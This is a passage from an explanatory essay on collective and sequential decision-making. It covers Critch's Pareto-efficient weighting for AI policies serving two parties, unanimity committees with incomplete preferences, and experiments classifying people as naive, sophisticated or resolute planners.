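At the outset, the outcome in the rain counts nine times as much toward the first member's expected utility as toward the second's. A plan that is efficient at the outset therefore weights their utilities 0.9 and 0.1 once it has rained. With those weights, giving the first member the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the group would keep to the bet.

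The cake and its values come from Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, where the bet is on whether a robot's sensors will see the cake with a red or a green tint. He was asking how two parties, such as two countries or a couple, could agree on what an AI system should do for both of them. His general result is that a policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, it maximises this sum after every series of observations:

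first weight × (probability the first party gave the observations) × (first party's expected utility) + the same product for the second party

Each party's expected utility uses that party's own beliefs. The weights shift towards whoever predicted the observations better. If both parties have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the weights never change.

This shift can be large. If each member gives the same probabilities for each of three days, independently, and it rains on all three, the first member has 729 times the second's weight. Critch concedes that it seems odd to reward good forecasting with more weight on the forecaster's interests, but he didn't assume the shift. Without it, the members would forgo a bet that both wanted. No policy with fixed weights can produce the bet on the cake, and every such policy is worse than the bet for at least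 one member.

The agreement behind such a bet is odd, however, since the members favour the same plan only because they disagree about the rain. At least one of them is badly wrong. If they compromised on a probability of 0.5 for rain, the bet would be worth 15 to each, less than splitting the cake. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. He leaves open what happens when one of them has private information or gains by misreporting a belief. Efficiency also doesn't ensure fairness, since a policy that serves only one party is efficient too.

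A group could instead try to settle on one set of beliefs for all its decisions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a known obstacle. When the members maximise expected utility and the group respects their unanimous preferences, the group can give weight to every member only if they already share the same beliefs.

Also, once it has rained, the second member, who lost the bet, gives up 20 by keeping to the plan. In a veto process like Jaffray's, that member would veto the plan unless they tolerated a loss of at least 20. A written contract or a machine that neither member can reprogram would solve the problem, but a promise might not.

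### When every member can block a change

Some groups use no weights and act only when everyone agrees. Bastianello and colleagues note that this rule can't rank two policies if two experts disagree about them. John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, that a group can handle such cases by staying in its current state.

His example is a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They make a change only if it leaves neither of them worse off. If they have a plain pizza, they accept either topping, but once they have a pepperoni or mushroom pizza, they refuse to swap it for the other. The pizza they end up with therefore depends on which one they started with and which offer came first.

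These preferences are incomplete: for some pairs of options, the committee neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would switch for a small bonus, but the committee might refuse a mushroom pizza even with a free drink, because the drink doesn't make up for the lost pepperoni. No single utility function can describe this behaviour. But the committee never pays a series of fees only to end up with the option it started with, because each change it accepts leaves nobody worse off. Wentworth argues that the converse also holds, so that with finitely many options, any preferences without cycles are those of some committee that requires unanimity. His argument doesn't cover uncertainty. He compares such a committee to a financial market, whose behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

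### How a committee can still do badly

Wentworth's committee doesn't give up gains it already has, but it can miss improvements that take more than one step. Suppose one proposal would raise the first member's utility by 5 and lower the second's by 2, and a later proposal would lower the first's by 2 and raise the second's by 5. Accepting both would leave each member 3 better off. But if the committee considers them one at a time, the member who would lose vetoes each proposal, and the committee ends up with a dominated plan. The members could agree to both as a package, but once the first proposal has taken effect, the first member gains by blocking the second proposal.

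A committee with no fallback option can do worse. Suppose it has to fill a post. It first decides whether to appoint Ana and, if it turns her down, must choose between Ben and Cara.

| Candidate | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Cara | 5 | 1 |

The two members disagree about Ana and Ben, and also about Ben and Cara. If each member could block any appointment, nobody would get the job. So suppose the committee may choose any option unless both members prefer another that is still available. It may then pass up Ana, intending to hire Ben, and later hire Cara because the first member prefers her to Ben, even though both members prefer Ana to Cara. The rule that eliminates only dominated plans led to the same kind of loss in Huntley and Troffaes's example.

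In 2023, Sami Petersen proposed the remedy of never taking an option that is worse than one passed up earlier. Under this rule, the committee may not hire Cara after turning down Ana, so it hires Ben. It could still have hired Ana at the start, so the rule doesn't require it to complete its preferences by ranking Ana against Ben.

The rule violates separability, because the choice between Ben and Cara depends on Ana, who is no longer available. A committee that met for the first time at the second stage could hire either. The members therefore need a record of what they have turned down and a reason to respect it. The first member scores Cara at 5 and Ben at 2, so once Ana is unavailable, it would gain 3 if the committee broke the rule and hired Cara. McClennen's resolute agent would keep to the rule, but the first member may not.

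The rule also works only if the committee considers at the first stage which options might disappear. If Ben withdraws after the committee has turned Ana down, only Cara is left, and the rule forbids appointing her.

Even with perfect compliance, the members may regret having vetoes. Suppose they expect one offer, and it is equally likely that the first member would gain 5 and the second lose 2, or the reverse. With vetoes, whoever would lose blocks the offer, and neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 1.5. Petersen's rule doesn't require them to make that agreement, because refusing the offer is never worse for both of them than accepting it. They would do better to replace their vetoes with fixed weights before the offer arrives, though once it arrives, the member who stands to lose 2 will want the veto back.

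## How people behave in multi-stage choice experiments

Experiments are needed to find out how readily people drop a plan when keeping to it means giving something up. Hey and Lotito (2007) point out in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that asking people about their plans doesn't work. If nothing depends on the answer, people have no incentive to answer honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. If they have to do whatever they say, they are committing themselves in advance, which is a different decision problem.

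### Four versions of one choice

Experimenters can instead extend Etchart-Vincent's comparison between deciding in advance and deciding on arrival to four versions of one choice. With payoffs from one of Hey and Lotito's trees, which resembles the Allais tree, the versions are:

| Version | What the person chooses between |
|---|---|
| Alone | £30 for sure, or a 0.8 chance of £50 |
| On arrival | The same options, after surviving a 0.75 chance of getting nothing |
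| In advance | The same options, but the person has to decide before that draw |
| Single draw | A 0.25 chance of £30, or a 0.2 chance of £50 |

Each step down the table tests one condition. Separability requires the same choice alone and on arrival, dynamic consistency requires the same choice on arrival and in advance, and reduction requires the same choice in advance and in a single draw. Independence requires the same choice in the first version and the last. Someone with Allais's preferences takes the £30 in the first and the gamble in the last, so they must switch somewhere in between.

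Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, gave different decision trees to different groups and paid them real money. They found that people violated timing independence, roughly the principle that it shouldn't matter whether someone chooses before or after the chance event. Etchart-Vincent concluded from this experiment and a 2000 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues that people mostly respect separability and systematically violate dynamic consistency.

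Both experiments have limits. Comparing groups shows that choices differ on average but can't show that any one person changed their mind. According to Hey and Lotito, Busemeyer and colleagues did not use the kind of financial incentives that economists require.

Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the different versions to the same people, so they could see which conditions each person violated. More than a quarter of their subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the other three conditions. This is possible because two switches can cancel out. For example, someone might take the £30 when it is offered alone and when choosing on arrival, switch to the gamble when choosing in advance, and switch back to the 0.25 chance of £30 in the single draw. An experimenter who saw only the first and last of these choices would find no violation.

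Errors alone could produce a group of about this size. Suppose someone really prefers the £30 option in all four versions but picks the wrong option one time in five. They would then give different answers to a repeated question 32 per cent of the time, within the 25 to 35 per cent range that Hey and Lotito report from earlier experiments. If they answered each version once, they would satisfy independence and violate two other conditions 27 per cent of the time.

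*Ever since Allais* reports an experiment in which most subjects' departures from independence were minor compared with their departures from more basic conditions, such as having a consistent ranking or preferring more to less. Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers are all supposed to satisfy those conditions. So when someone's answers conflict across two versions of a tree, the difference between the versions may have little to do with the conflict.

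### Choices from the urn

Later experiments with unknown probabilities support Etchart-Vincent's reading. *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) used an urn with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportions. Participants chose twice between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and in one of the two choices green also paid. They then made both choices again, supposing they had learned that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid 4 euros. The analysis excludes six of the 90 participants, who had no confidence in at least one of their choices.

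Once green is impossible, both questions offer the same bet, so separability requires the same answer to both. Dynamic consistency requires people to repeat their original answers. Of the 84 participants, 77 per cent satisfied separability and 32 per cent were dynamically consistent. Random answers would satisfy separability half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time. Among the 52 people whose first answers showed that they disliked or liked ambiguity, 79 per cent satisfied separability and only 12 per cent were dynamically consistent, fewer than random answers would produce.

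The answers also suggest how people update. Among ambiguity-averse participants who satisfied separability, 83 per cent bet on yellow after learning that the ball was not green. The worst-case rule predicts this bet if people update every distribution they had in mind, but it predicts a bet on blue if they keep only the distributions that made the announcement most likely.

Participants in this experiment answered all four questions on one sheet before any draw, so none of them received the news. The experiment in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) did give its 157 participants the news. A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and the even cards had the same mix. Participants first chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and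 a colour to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. A correct bet paid 10 euros.

The first choice allowed people to hedge. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix, while betting on red both times wins with 66. Once people know that the card is odd, they can no longer hedge, because the number of blue cards among the 100 odd cards could be anything from 1 to 67. A subject who dislikes ambiguity then has a reason to switch to red.

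Overall, 73 per cent of participants satisfied separability and 66 per cent were dynamically consistent. But the 66 per cent includes many people who bet on red from the start and stayed with it, although the hedge had a better chance of winning. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these people were avoiding ambiguity in the simplest way they could see. Without them, dynamic consistency falls to 39 per cent. The clearest evidence of inconsistency is that 17 of the 22 ambiguity-averse participants who hedged at first switched to red after the announcement. Only 4 kept to their original choice.

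These 17 people did not necessarily lack resolve. They didn't know they would be choosing again, so they had no reason to prepare for a conflict. The plan also had little advantage to preserve, since its one extra winning card added only 5 cents to the expected prize. After the announcement, a bet on blue guaranteed only 1 winning card in 100, worth 10 cents on average, while a bet on red guaranteed 33, worth 3.30 euros. By the worst-case rule, sticking with blue meant giving up 3.20 euros to preserve a 5-cent advantage, which even a fairly tolerant later subagent might veto.

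### Inferring foresight from several menus

Dropping a plan shows that someone is inconsistent, but not whether they foresaw the conflict. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, work out what an observer can infer about this foresight from actions alone. Their method requires observing choices from several sets of options.

An invented example illustrates their two main tests. East and West are restaurants that both serve soup and fish. Only East has cake on Monday, and only West has it on Tuesday. One diner always chooses the restaurant without cake, and another always chooses the one with it. Both then order soup.

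The first diner can't be naive. What she planned to order at West on Monday was also available there on Tuesday, when she chose East, and what she planned to order at East on Tuesday was also available there on Monday, when she chose West. A naive diner expects to carry out her plan, so she would have to prefer each of these plans to the other. A sophisticated diner could make these choices if she knew that she would order cake wherever she saw it, because she could avoid it by going to the restaurant that doesn't serve it.

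The second diner can't be sophisticated. He ordered soup at East on Monday when cake was available, so he could predict that he would also order soup there on Tuesday, when the menu was shorter. By choosing West on Tuesday, he showed that he preferred soup at West to soup at East, but by the same reasoning, his choice on Monday showed that he preferred soup at East. He could be naive if he planned to order cake each day and changed his mind at the table.

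These conclusions hold only if tastes stay the same from one day to the next and each diner has a single best option. The method also can't distinguish resolve from a lack of temptation, because a resolute diner chooses in advance the meal she likes best and then orders it, just as someone who was never tempted would. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what the later self would choose if it started afresh.

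Observing only one set of choices is much less informative. Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford developed a test for consumers who are present-biased and know it. The test needs only one record of spending per person, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that some prices make it impossible to fail. If a good costs 8 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, every pattern with some consumption in each period passes.

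### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito tried to identify all three types directly. One of their decision trees works like McClennen's example with the 2,401-dollar prospect. People could accept a prospect with a 0.25 chance of £31 and £1 otherwise, or decline it for a 0.25 chance to choose between £30 for sure and a 0.8 chance of £50. With Allais's preferences, a sophisticated person accepts the first prospect, a resolute person declines it and later chooses the gamble on £50, and a naive person declines it but later takes the £30.

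Fifty students faced 12 trees, in three sets of four, with prizes of up to £150. They had 15 minutes to study and practise each set, and they also bid for the right to play each tree. The bids help distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones, because the two may make the same later choice but value the tree differently beforehand. If a tree gave people no way to avoid the later choice when chance led to it, a naive person who would take the £30 would still bid as if they were going to gamble. Hey and Lotito fixed the computer's random draws so that they could observe later choices that might otherwise never have arisen. They acknowledge this deception in their paper.

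They then fitted a model of each type to each student's 12 choices and 12 bids, assuming rank-dependent utility with random errors. The best-fitting type was naive for 25 students, resolute for 20 and sophisticated for 5. But the types behave differently only when people depart from expected utility. Among the 28 students who clearly did, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Some of these classifications are very uncertain. Hey and Lotito give a formula that converts the fit of each model into a probability, assuming initially that the three types are equally likely. For one student they present as naive, the formula gives about 34 per cent for naive and 33 per cent for each of the other types. The counts therefore suggest that this sample contained few sophisticated choosers, but they are less reliable evidence of whether naive or resolute choosers were more common.

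The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito. They suggest that the students used the 15 minutes to choose a strategy and realised that they would do better if they kept to it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since everyone had the same amount of time. If it is right, people who face a decision without time to plan may be less resolute.

Later studies disagree about which type is most common. In *Dynamic decision making*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) asked people to divide a sum of money in two stages, with a chance event in between. They classified most people as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive.

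In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2020) also used two-stage allocations but kept the probabilities unknown. His 58 subjects watched 20 coloured balls tumbling in a transparent machine, too fast to count. In each of 60 problems, they divided tokens between red, blue and yellow, knowing that only the tokens on the colour drawn would pay. They then learned one colour that had not been drawn, lost the tokens they had placed on it, and could move the rest.

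The choices of about half of the subjects fitted expected utility. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. Georgalos inferred these types from how subjects moved their tokens. In his worked example, a naive subject who dislikes ambiguity shifts towards an even split after the news. A sophisticated subject has already put more on the less likely colour and then moves tokens the other way.

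Part of the disagreement may come from how studies treat expected utility. Expected-utility maximisers have no reason to change their plans, so experimenters may call them resolute even though they never felt a conflict. Georgalos puts them in a separate category, but Hey and Panaccione do not. Hey and Lotito classed 20 students as resolute, but only 12 when they counted just those who clearly departed from expected utility.

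That doesn't explain why Georgalos found so many sophisticated subjects while Hey and Lotito found so few. Georgalos's subjects made 60 similar decisions and had more opportunity to learn how they would react to news. But he also assumed particular rules for scoring allocations and updating beliefs, and a different model might classify the same people differently. The news his subjects received was simulated, since no ball left the machine until the end, when each subject was paid for one problem.

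Etchart-Vincent's reading describes fresh choices better than it describes people's behavior in general. When experimenters ask the same question before and after people receive new information, most people who dislike ambiguity answer the second question as if it stood alone. But when people can study the whole decision tree beforehand, a sizeable minority seem to let their original plan guide them, which violates separability.

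### Planning for other people

In a 2014 experiment on collective choice, Jackson and Yariv had people choose payments at different dates on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners showed present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent, which fits Jackson and Yariv's theorem.

But as Millner and Heal objected, the planners never returned to an earlier choice, so they had no plan to abandon. Each planner also decided alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a committee would behave if its members could bargain, appeal to an earlier agreement or block a change.

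### Setting tolerances and relying on resolve

None of these experiments tested a veto procedure or measured a tolerance in Jaffray's sense. Sticking to a plan shows at most that the person's tolerance was large enough on that occasion, and dropping one shows that it was too small, but neither shows how large the tolerance was.

An experimenter could find the limit by varying the sure payment. Suppose that, outside any plan, a person would swap the £50 gamble for any sure sum above £28. The same person then agrees to a plan that includes the gamble, after hearing why the plan is better overall. If they keep to the plan until the sure sum reaches £33, their tolerance at that decision is £5. Repeating the procedure with a larger overall benefit would show whether tolerance grows with the stakes for the other subagents. Jaffray's fixed limit doesn't allow for such growth.

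The experimenter would have to repeat each question because people's answers vary. If a person's switching point moves by £5 from one day to the next, an apparent tolerance of £5 is weak evidence of real tolerance. Errors also matter when nobody objects to the plan. If a plan requires five later decisions and each has a one in five chance of going wrong, people will carry out the whole plan only about a third of the time. Mistakes are probably rarer when one option is clearly better, so a planner can make a plan more robust by avoiding close decisions.

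Whether to rely on resolve depends on what the planner knows about the person. In the Enter tree, a root that averages over its uncertainty should enter only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that the later subagent will settle. Of the 28 students in Hey and Lotito's experiment who departed from expected utility, 12 (43 per cent) were resolute. A planner who knew only that the later subagent came from a similar group should therefore stay out or pay for commitment. Evidence that this person had kept to similar plans before could justify entering.

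Commitment has a different weakness in that people have to realise they need it, and naive people don't. Etchart-Vincent takes the existence of Alcoholics Anonymous, Weight Watchers and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that many people foresee their own lapses, but membership shows only that those who joined saw a need. If naive choosers are as common as Hey and Lotito's results suggest, someone else may have to point out the conflict before many people will accept a penalty or a restriction.
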